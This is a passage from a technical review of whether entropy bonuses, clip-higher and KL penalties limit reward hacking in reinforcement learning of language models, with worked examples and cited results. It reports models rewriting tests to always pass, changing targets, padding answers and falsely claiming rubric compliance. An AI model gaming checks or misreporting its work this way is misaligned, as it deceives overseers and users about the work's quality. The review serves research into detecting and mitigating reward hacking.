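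They cap the bonus, reduce its weight as training goes on, and give it only to correct answers. In their comparison, this last restriction prevented the collapse, but it is also the hardest safeguard to apply with a reward model because it requires checking whether answers are correct. A developer could instead give the bonus only to responses that the reward model scores above some threshold, but successful exploits would then receive it too. If the reward model also gave longer responses higher scores, padding would raise both the score and the diversity bonus.

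Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use a curiosity bonus that pays a response for being surprising to the policy that wrote it. For a response of T tokens, it is the average negative log-probability:

$$B=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})$$

They warn that an uncapped bonus could lead the policy to write improbable, low-quality text, and they call this reward hacking. Their total reward is therefore

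$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

where r is the original reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets its maximum size relative to r, and ω_t is a weight that falls during training. The maximum keeps the bonus from turning a penalty into a reward.

In maths training with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the bonus helped only when its weight fell during training. Plain GRPO averaged 48.2% over four benchmarks, and adding the bonus at a constant weight also gave 48.2%. A linear decline in the weight gave 48.7% and a cosine-shaped one 49.7%. Keeping the bonus strong at first and then cutting it abruptly gave the best result, 50.6%.

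The maximum bonus makes sense for an answer check that gives +1 or −1, because |r| is then 1 for every response. It makes much less sense for a preference model, whose scores have no natural zero. If κ is 2, a response that scores 1 can get a bonus of at most 0.5. Adding 5 to every score, which should make no difference, raises that maximum to 3. If scores can be negative, a very bad response with a score of −8 can get a larger bonus than a mediocre one with a score of 1. A developer would first have to set a scale for the maximum, for instance by basing it on the spread of scores within a group.

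Even a well-capped curiosity bonus favours rare exploits more directly than an entropy bonus does, because it depends on which token the policy samples. An entropy bonus at a given position is the same for every sampled token. Dai and colleagues prove that, with the curiosity bonus, more surprising correct responses gain proportionally more probability than less surprising ones. This helps the policy learn unfamiliar solutions when an answer check determines what is correct. A reward model replaces correctness with a high score, so a rare exploit receives both the inflated score and a large bonus for being unusual.

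The bonus for an exploit shrinks as the exploit becomes common and less surprising, so it encourages the exploit most while it is still rare. This is the same period that made the difference between the two runs with "absolutely". Reducing the bonus's weight later keeps the policy from optimizing for the bonus itself, but it doesn't remove an exploit that is already common, because the reward model still rewards that exploit without the bonus.

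## The case that preserved entropy protects against over-optimisation

A flaw in the reward model does the most damage when every response the policy produces exploits it. An entropy bonus stops the policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so it should limit the damage that any single overrated response can do. Theorists have formalised this intuition in a theorem showing that an entropy bonus protects against errors in the reward.

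### Training against an imaginary adversary

Suppose that once the policy has fixed its probabilities, an adversary can replace the proxy reward r with a worse reward r′, chosen from a limited set. For a single prompt, with a bonus of weight α on the entropy H of whole responses,

$$\max_\pi\Big[\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha H(\pi)\Big]=\max_\pi\ \min_{r'\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r'],\qquad \mathcal{R}=\Big\{r':\sum_y e^{(r(y)-r'(y))/\alpha}\le 1\Big\}$$

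The policy that maximises the proxy reward plus the entropy bonus also does best against the worst reward in the set. For a policy π, that worst reward is r′(y) = r(y) − α log π(y), and the average of −α log π(y) over the policy's responses is αH(π).

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of this for sequences of decisions. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the idea to any convex penalty on the policy. They let the adversary choose any reward r′ but penalise it for departing from the original reward r. Under entropy regularisation, this second penalty grows exponentially as r′ falls below r. They also proved that the resulting policy is optimal for the worst-case reward.

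Suppose a policy can give either an honest response, with a proxy reward of 1.0 and a true value of 1, or an exploit, with a proxy reward of 1.2 and no true value. Without an entropy bonus, the policy that maximises proxy reward always produces the exploit. With a bonus of weight α, the optimal policy's odds in favour of the exploit are exp(0.2/α). At a weight of 1, the exploit gets 55% of the probability and the policy's average true value is 0.45. At a weight of 0.05, the exploit gets 98% and the average true value drops to 0.02.

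So the protection is real, but it depends on a large weight. Eysenbach and Levine say themselves that their method is robust only with relatively large entropy coefficients, and they use a weight of 1 in their analysis. The bonuses in the maths runs had weights of 0.001 or 0.002. At 0.001, the odds in favour of the exploit are about 10⁸⁷ to 1. (Those bonuses applied to tokens rather than whole responses, so the comparison is rough, but there is a lot of room for roughness here.)

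GRPO weakens the protection further because it removes the scale of the rewards. With groups of 16 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the bonus balances the push towards the exploit when the exploit has about 97% of the probability, however small its reward advantage. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed reward. It also doesn't cover clip-higher, which adds no entropy term to the objective.

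Eysenbach and Levine illustrate their result with a simulated robot that pushes a puck to a goal. The robot learned a single route with ordinary training and many routes with an entropy bonus. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, the first policy almost always hit it, while the second often got round it because the obstacle blocked only some of its routes. A language model's varied responses may not give the same protection, because they can all share the same fault. If the reward model scores padding too highly, for example, the policy can write a thousand differently worded essays that are all padded.

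### Entropy also pays for worthless text

Another problem is that the adversary can never choose a reward r′ lower than r, because the exponentials in the constraint must add up to no more than 1, so each must be at most 1. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that a policy with an entropy bonus is therefore robust only to increases in the reward. An exploit is the opposite case, because its true value is lower than its score.

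The bonus has a more practical weakness too. Suppose there is one good response with a reward of 1 and 999 worthless ones with a reward of 0. At a weight of 1, the good response gets

$$\frac{e}{e+999}=0.27\%$$

of the probability. Even a correct reward can't prevent this, because the bonus pays the policy for spreading out over the other 999. At a weight of 0.1 the good response gets 96%, but at that weight the exploit in the previous example gets 88%. A weight large enough to hold back the exploit is also large enough to fill the output with junk.

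A KL penalty largely avoids this problem, because it combines an entropy bonus with the cross-entropy term that Slocum and colleagues weighted separately:

$$-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The cross-entropy term, on the right, acts as a pull towards the reference policy.

The following example combines the two problems to compare the pull with the bonus. It has one good response with a reward of 1, one exploit with a reward of 1.2, and 998 worthless responses with a reward of 0. The reference gives the good response a probability of 50% and the exploit 0.1%, and spreads the rest over the worthless responses. The table gives the best policy's probabilities under each measure.

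| Weight | Good response, entropy bonus | Exploit, entropy bonus | Good response, KL penalty | Exploit, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 0.14 | 17% | 70% | 99% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 98% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 100% | about 0 | about 100% |

No entropy weight gives the good response a probability of more than about 17%. The KL penalty works over a wide range of weights, though it also fails when the weight is too small. Its advantage comes entirely from the reference, which in this example already favours the good response and rarely produces the exploit. A reference that often produced the exploit would pull the policy towards it.

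The same difference appears at individual tokens. An entropy bonus favours spreading 1% of the probability over 100,000 irrelevant tokens, which brings the entropy at that position to 0.171. A KL penalty also rewards that entropy, but it includes a pull towards the reference. If the reference gives the likeliest token a probability of 0.99 and each irrelevant token 10⁻¹⁰, the pull subtracts 0.240, more than the entropy adds, so a policy under a KL penalty loses by the change.

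### Why the pull matters when the reward model is unreliable

Reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training examples. An entropy bonus encourages the policy to try all such text equally. The pull toward the reference model discourages it, provided that the reference model's outputs resemble those examples.

Brekelmans and colleagues derive the adversary's limits under a KL penalty. The condition becomes

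$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r'(y))/\beta}\le1$$

The reference probabilities add up to 1, so the adversary can now lower some rewards, as long as it raises others. In the earlier example, the honest response scores 1.0 and the exploit scores 1.2. If the reference policy gives them equal probability and β is 1, the worst case lowers the exploit's reward by 0.095 and raises the honest response's by 0.105. Both rewards are then 1.105, so shifting probability between the two responses doesn't change the policy's expected reward.

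The theorem doesn't directly cover reward hacking when the reward model's only error is to overrate an exploit. The exploit's true value here is 1.2 below its score, while the honest response's score is correct. Lowering one reward and leaving the rest unchanged breaks the theorem's condition at any value of β.

It does give a weaker guarantee, because adding a constant to the true values v can bring them into the permitted set. Subtracting the constant again afterwards leaves

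$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{(r(y)-v(y))/\beta}\Big]$$

For the best policy in the two-response example, this guarantees an average true value of at least 0.33 at β = 1, where the actual value is 0.45. At β = 0.05, it guarantees only 0.001.

The last term is the loss caused by the reward model's errors, and it depends on how often the reference policy would produce the responses that contain them. An exploit with an error of 1.2 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference adds a loss of 0.00002 at β = 1, 0.10 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 0.05 and 1.08 at β = 0.01. A moderate KL penalty therefore keeps the loss from rare errors small, while a very weak one leaves the policy almost fully exposed to them. An entropy bonus has no reference policy, so it lacks this protection against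 rare errors.

How well this works depends on whether the reference and the reward model were trained on similar text. Their training data often differ somewhat. For its dialogue experiments, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the starting policies on ShareGPT conversations and the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Staying close to the starting policy would then keep responses similar to the policy's training data, but not necessarily to the reward model's.

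### When errors have heavy tails

The exponential average in that last term is infinite at every β when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. The bound then guarantees nothing, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

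Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t² under the reference. Take a policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise picks a response with an error above 10,000. Those responses have an average error of 20,000, so the policy's average reward rises by about 200, while its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.13 nats. If the policy instead picks such responses one time in 10,000, but with errors above 100 million, the reward rises by about 20,000 and the divergence falls to 0.003 nats. The policy is nearly indistinguishable from the reference and no better, yet its reward can grow without limit. No fixed value of β prevents this, because the penalty shrinks while the reward grows.

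Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues show that with such errors, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same result, adds the condition that the error must be independent of true utility. Suppose quality and error are independent under the reference policy, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, true quality rises by 2 and the proxy reward, which is the sum of quality and error, rises by 4. Half of the apparent gain is therefore real, and in this example weakening the penalty always raises true quality.

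In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold reward rose and then fell. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since features that fool a reward model, such as padding, may also make a response worse. If the error in the example has twice the spread of quality and a correlation of −0.8 with it, the best policy lowers true quality by 0.6/β, even without heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text to measure the tails of actual reward models, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ. An LLM judge that marks out of ten can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, because its errors are never larger than ten. But when the KL weight β is small enough, an error of a fraction of a point is enough to dominate what the policy learns, so light tails give little protection to a developer who sets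 β to 0.001 or zero.

### Penalising a change inside the model

Miao and colleagues offer the most direct experimental support for this case, though they didn't set out to test entropy. A language model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one layer to the next. A layer's energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering it minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. In the final layer, energy loss rose gradually during PPO training, and it rose most on responses that showed signs of hacking.

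Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\hat r=r-\eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{start}}-\Delta E_{\text{policy}}\big|$$

ΔE_start is the starting model's energy loss on the prompt, ΔE_policy is the current policy's, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a gold reward, they measured hacking in three ways. GPT-4 labelled dialogue responses against a list of known hacking behaviours, and human raters agreed with its labels more than 95% of the time. They tracked win rates during training, and they looked for outliers in the internal representation of a separate reward model, InfoRM. For summaries they relied on InfoRM, because GPT-4 couldn't identify hacks precisely. Plain PPO's win rate fell sharply late in training, but EPPO's did not, and the distributions plotted for EPPO no longer contained responses labelled as hacks.

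The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The rest were ties.

| Opponent, from Miao and colleagues | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |

EPPO's advantage over PPO with a KL penalty was smaller on other models. With Mistral-7B, EPPO won 36% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 34%. The KL penalty also prevented the late collapse, but Miao and colleagues argue that it limited the policy's gains by restricting what the policy could explore.

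They interpret EPPO as a form of entropy regularisation, which would make it evidence for the protective case. The argument rests on an upper bound on the entropy of the output Y, with σ a positive constant and a the average energy of the outgoing hidden state minus that of the incoming one:

$$H(Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E+a)^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

This doesn't support the interpretation very well. An upper bound limits how high entropy can go, so raising the bound needn't raise entropy. The proof also assumes that the prompt determines the response, which makes the entropy of responses to any one prompt zero. The entropy in the bound therefore measures how much responses vary across prompts, whereas clip-higher and entropy bonuses are supposed to preserve variety among responses to the same prompt.

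The definition of a as minus the average energy loss is also a problem. It makes the expectation in the bound the variance of energy loss across prompts, so the bound wouldn't change if training raised energy loss by the same amount on every prompt.

EPPO penalises distance from the starting model, measured inside the network rather than in its output probabilities. This makes it more like a KL penalty than an entropy bonus, so its results are better evidence for keeping the policy close to the starting model than for preserving entropy. Miao and colleagues report neither the policy's entropy nor a run with an ordinary entropy bonus, either of which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

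*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* compares adversarial training with and without entropy regularisation. One model learns to write faulty steps in maths solutions that a reward model will accept, while the reward model learns to catch them. Both are trained with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. A separate model then used the finished reward model to choose its steps, and its accuracy was 85.2% with entropy regularisation and 80.9% without it. The paper attributes the difference to the bonus stabilising training. The bonus may also have helped the first model find a wider variety of exploits, which is useful when the reward model trains on them but would be harmful if the reward model stayed fixed.

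### A hack that sampling made less frequent

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment where hacking can be measured exactly. The model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes a solution file and a test file, and earns the proxy reward if the test passes. It can pass the test by solving the problem, by making the test always return "true", or by changing the target to something easier. A separate check against the original problem supplies the true reward, which training never uses. A hack is any response that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

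Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with GRPO. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to hack on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, roughly 1.2% of which were hacks, before repeating the reinforcement learning. Several now learned to hack, although all of them had started with hacking rates near zero, while Llama-3.1-8B still did not. In a follow-up with 2,000 solutions and three smaller models, hacking began later when 5% of the solutions were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

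Khalifa and colleagues compared two of the hacking models under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and under sampling at temperature 1.

| Qwen2.5 model, from Khalifa and colleagues | Hacking rate, greedy | Hacking rate, sampled | Usual hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned on o4-mini solutions first | 96.3% | 85.0% | Rewriting the test |
| 3B, reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changing the target |

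They interpret the first row as a sign of mode collapse, in which fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning concentrated the model's probability on a single stereotyped hack. If they are right, the result would fit the case that preserved entropy protects against over-optimisation, since the most collapsed model would also be the one that hacks most.

The gap between the two rates is odd evidence for collapse, however, because a policy that had truly collapsed onto one response would also produce it under sampling, making the two rates almost equal. The 7B model's rates fit a policy that hacks with a probability of about 0.88 on nearly every problem, since sampling preserves that probability and greedy decoding pushes it close to 1. The 3B model's equal rates could come from a policy that always hacks on 60% of problems and never on the others, which would be more collapsed than the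 7B policy. Other combinations of per-problem probabilities would produce the same rates, so the rates alone can't settle which policy is more collapsed.

The types of hack are better evidence of collapse, because each model converged on one type, even if its wording still varied. Under both decoding methods, practically every hack by the 7B model rewrote the test, and every hack by the 3B model changed the target.

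Sampling reduced the 7B model's hacking by 11 points, a change in the direction the theory predicts. But we can't tell from the rates whether legitimate solutions or failed attempts replaced the hacks. Khalifa and colleagues also changed the randomness only after training, so they didn't test the effect of an exploration measure that keeps entropy high throughout training. And the reward came from a test that the model could edit, not from a fallible reward model.

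### Does low entropy cause hacking or follow from it?

Hacked policies may well have low entropy without low entropy causing the hacking. Suppose a policy chooses between one honest response and one exploit. When the exploit has a probability of 1%, the entropy is 0.056 nats. It rises to 0.693 as the exploit reaches 50%, then falls back to 0.056 as the exploit reaches 99%. The shift towards the exploit causes both the rise and the fall, and entropy alone doesn't distinguish the honest policy at the start from the hacked one at the end.

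A third factor can also both lower entropy and increase hacking. Repeated updates on old samples may have done this in the *ODIN* runs. In *Countdown-Code*, the fine-tuning examples included hacks before any reinforcement learning began, which might explain both the narrow choice of hack and its high frequency.

Over-optimisation doesn't require low entropy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward also fell under best-of-n sampling, where the model that writes the candidates keeps all its entropy and the selection alone causes the fall. More varied candidates even create more opportunities for errors in the reward model's scores.

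Low entropy might still make hacking harder to reverse. Once every rollout in a group uses the same exploit and scores about the same, the algorithm has no honest response to reinforce. A policy with higher entropy would still sample some honest responses, but they can reverse the hacking only if something also changes the scores. While an honest response scores 1.0 and the exploit 1.2, the honest one gets a negative advantage each time it appears, and the entropy bonus only slows the decline in its probability or keeps it low.

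## The case that the reward and the starting model decide the outcome

If an entropy bonus only slows the policy's move towards an exploit, exploration settings may matter less than the reward and the starting model. On this view, the reward determines which exploits earn a high reward and how high it is, the starting model determines how often the policy produces them, and clip-higher or an entropy bonus can at most change how soon the policy adopts them.

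Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied the reward or the starting model and kept the exploration settings fixed. These experiments can show that the reward and the starting model matter a great deal, but not that exploration matters little.

### Known biases in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment, CHERRL, in which the researchers choose the exploit themselves. It uses two copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as judges. One marks each response against a rubric and gives it a clean score between 0 and 1. The other looks for one chosen feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

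$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b,\qquad b\in\{0,1\}$$

With the usual α of 0.5, the feature is worth half the full range of the clean score. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum with GRPO, and the clean score is the gold reward. Two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average.

The four features were particular words or phrases (such as "feel free"), a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues planted each of them in training on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking became dominant in six of the eight runs.

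They define onset as the first step at which the smoothed average bonus per rollout and the smoothed share of top-scoring rollouts that contain the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with the bonus between 0.08 and 0.12 and the share between 15% and 30%, and took the most frequent result. An average bonus of 0.08 means that 16% of rollouts already contain the feature.

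| Run, from Wang and colleagues | Onset (range across thresholds) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
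| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The VerInstruct runs use IFBench, a test of instruction following, as the benchmark, and the other runs use HealthBench. Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4.

On HealthBench, changing only the planted feature moved onset from step 68 to step 460. By comparison, the earlier calculation suggested that clip-higher could shorten the time an exploit takes to spread by about a quarter, and only under favourable assumptions.

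Wang and colleagues explain the differences in onset with an odds ratio, which measures whether a feature B is more common in responses that succeed at the task, T, than in those that fail:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid T)\big)}{P(B\mid\neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid\neg T)\big)}$$

If 10% of failed responses contain self-praise, a ratio of 1 means that 10% of successful responses do too, and a ratio of 0.53 means that 5.6% do. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps, before onset in any run, and counted a clean score above 0.5 as success.

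They suggest that a feature with a high ratio spreads early because training reinforces it along with the good responses that contain it. A feature with a low ratio gets little of this reinforcement, or even competes with learning the task.

In both datasets, a lower ratio always goes with a later onset, which fits this explanation. With three biases in each dataset, this order would appear in both by chance about one time in 36. But small differences between the ratios are unreliable. When Wang and colleagues repeated the VerInstruct format run with other bonus sizes, the ratio varied between 0.86 and 0.95, or between 0.93 and 1.07 when they used only the first 30 steps. The clearest result is that self-praise had by far the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

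Even for self-praise, the association looks too weak to cause the whole delay. Suppose half of the responses without self-praise succeed. At an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of those with it do. If success were worth one point and failure zero, self-praise would lower a response's average reward by 0.15 through fewer successes and add 0.5 directly. It should have raised the total reward from the start, yet it took more than 450 steps to reach the threshold. A feature can also spread slowly because few rollouts contain it, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

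After onset, how fast a feature spreads seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. In five of the six runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the run with the three-part format. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the particular words every time, the tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

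A larger bonus didn't make the format spread faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The particular words on HealthBench reached 20% sooner with a larger bonus, at step 139, 93 or 80, and then took only 18 to 29 more steps to reach 60%. This suggests that the starting model's abilities can limit hacking more than the size of the reward does, though one slow exploit is weak support for a general rule.

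### A better judge, and a rubric with gaps

CHERRL's biases are artificial, so it can't show how much a judge's ordinary errors matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two different judges and otherwise identical GRPO settings.

On the starting policy's responses, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel was not used in training.

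Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the rubric criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the share of this new credit that the panel rejected:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria, and w is a criterion's weight in the rubric. N_t is 1 for a newly credited criterion and 0 otherwise, and J_t is 1 if all three panel members mark the criterion as failed.

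| Judge used in training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Same, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A share like this can rise even when the number of false credits stays the same. If 39 of 100 new credits are false, and the genuine ones later fall from 61 to 21 while the false ones stay at 39, the false share rises to 65%. The rise could therefore mean that the policy was running out of genuine improvements rather than hacking faster. But the weak judge's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, which is over-optimisation under either reading.

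Results on HealthBench were similar. The medical policy scored 0.214 before training. With the weak judge, it peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still at 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But with the weak medical judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. Starting from a larger model also gave no protection here.

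Of about 53,000 false credits, 36% occurred because the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, 35% because it credited something that the response only implied, and 29% because it matched the criterion too loosely. The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the proportions of the three causes were similar for both and hardly changed during training.

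If the policy had been discovering new exploits, we might expect the proportions to shift. The proportions look more like the result of amplifying errors that the policy's ordinary answers already triggered. If so, there was little left for exploration to discover. But the categories are broad, so a new exploit could easily fall into an existing one.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. Judges from the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it.

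Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain and less than 9% was on things it should avoid. For example, a rubric might give one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. A policy that adds a few paragraphs might gain two points for facts and lose the point for accuracy, for a net gain of one, and any further false claims would not lower the score.

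During training, the share of content criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric, so the evidence for the explanation is correlational. The strong judge did help, since overall quality fell by 0.95 points with it and by 2.26 with the weak one. Higher entropy wouldn't have changed what the rubrics left out, and a more varied policy could have padded its answers in more ways.

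### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A developer without a better judge can still change how its scores enter training. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which compares each response y with a reference response y_ref to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that annotators would prefer the response to the reference. It can't exceed 1 and levels off once a response is clearly better than the reference, so raising the score further adds very little reward.

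Suppose the reference response scores 3, a good response 7 and an exploit 12. PAR shrinks the gap between the good response and the exploit from 5 points to 0.018. If the KL weight is 0.05 and the reference policy is equally likely to produce either response, the optimal policy's odds of producing the exploit rather than the good response fall from about 10⁴³ to 1 to about 1.4 to 1.

GRPO can undo much of this because it rescales the rewards in each group. If the exploit appears with honest responses that score 1, 3 and 5, PAR lowers the exploit's advantage from +1.63 to +1.09 and raises the best honest response's from −0.06 to +0.74. But if the three honest responses all score 7, the exploit's advantage is +1.73 with or without PAR. The ceiling therefore protects least when the honest responses are all equally good.

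Fu and colleagues report that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PAR still resisted reward hacking after two passes through the data. *ODIN* hints that the shape of the reward can matter more than the clip, since the benefit of a tighter clip became unclear once the reward was capped.

### The same training from two starting points

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the judge fixed and prepared the policy for reinforcement learning in two ways, both using a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learned to reproduce complete answers written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each step. They then trained both versions with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

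After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's responses to science questions for claiming correctness or compliance with the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the distilled policy's.

One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. The judge gave full marks to the fine-tuned policy's response, which claimed to contain the full derivation, to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric's criteria. The distilled policy's response, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

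A phrase search can also flag honest responses, so the researchers had the same judge score the flagged ones again, with instructions to quote evidence and ignore unsupported claims. The fine-tuned policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled policy's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

By then, the fine-tuned policy had little chance of recovering. In 41.2% of its groups, all eight rollouts received full marks on the rubric, so those groups gave the algorithm no differences in rubric score to learn from.

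*OPD Before RL* included Clip-Cov, which is designed to preserve entropy, in its default reinforcement learning settings, but this didn't prevent hacking in the fine-tuned policy. This is some of the best evidence that the starting model can outweigh an exploration measure, although the paper didn't run the same comparison without Clip-Cov.

Entropy may still have played a part. In a comparison on HealthBench with a 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning left the policy with lower entropy than distillation did, which fits the view that entropy protects against over-optimisation. When the researchers raised the fine-tuned policy's entropy by sampling more varied answers from the teacher, its training reward after 200 steps was 0.709, compared with 0.711 with the original answers. This suggests that low entropy didn't hold back its reward, but the test didn't measure reward hacking.

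A simpler explanation is that the fine-tuning examples taught the exploit. The teacher's instructions told it to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, but its answers may still have claimed compliance. In *Countdown-Code*, too, a small share of hacks among the examples was enough for several models to learn hacking later.

However, when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score, the fine-tuned policy learned another exploit. It wrote outlines with instructions to provide an explanation or an example, but supplied neither. By step 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of its responses, and stricter marking cut its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The distilled policy's scores again changed little. The wording of the teacher's instructions may have influenced which exploit the policy learned, but it can't fully explain why the policy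 learned one.

### Entropy bonuses in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) varied the entropy bonus. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grids described in text. Training used an observed reward as a proxy, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted.

In one grid, Boat Race, the policy should complete laps of a track but earns its reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can therefore keep earning reward by stepping on and off the same tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

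With an entropy weight of 0.01, the policies settled on the same exploits as before. At 0.1, they produced incoherent text and their rewards fluctuated at large negative values. In another grid, prompting the policy to explore delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that varying individual tokens is the wrong kind of exploration for this problem, because escaping the exploit means committing to a different route for many moves. Suppose a lap takes eight moves, and a policy that has learned to step back and forth has a 0.1 probability of continuing round the track at each move. It then completes a lap once in 100 million attempts. If an entropy bonus doubled the probability of continuing at each move, the policy would complete a lap once in about 390,000 attempts, still too rarely for most training runs.

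This is the most direct evidence that an entropy bonus makes little difference to hacking, but it covers only one kind of exploit. The policies found the exploit immediately, so the bonus could not have sped up its discovery. Çağatan and Zhao tested two bonus weights, one ten times the other, and left out the training curves for those runs. The reward was also a fixed rule, so the results don't show how entropy interacts with the errors of a learned reward.

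### Exploits that are rare at the start

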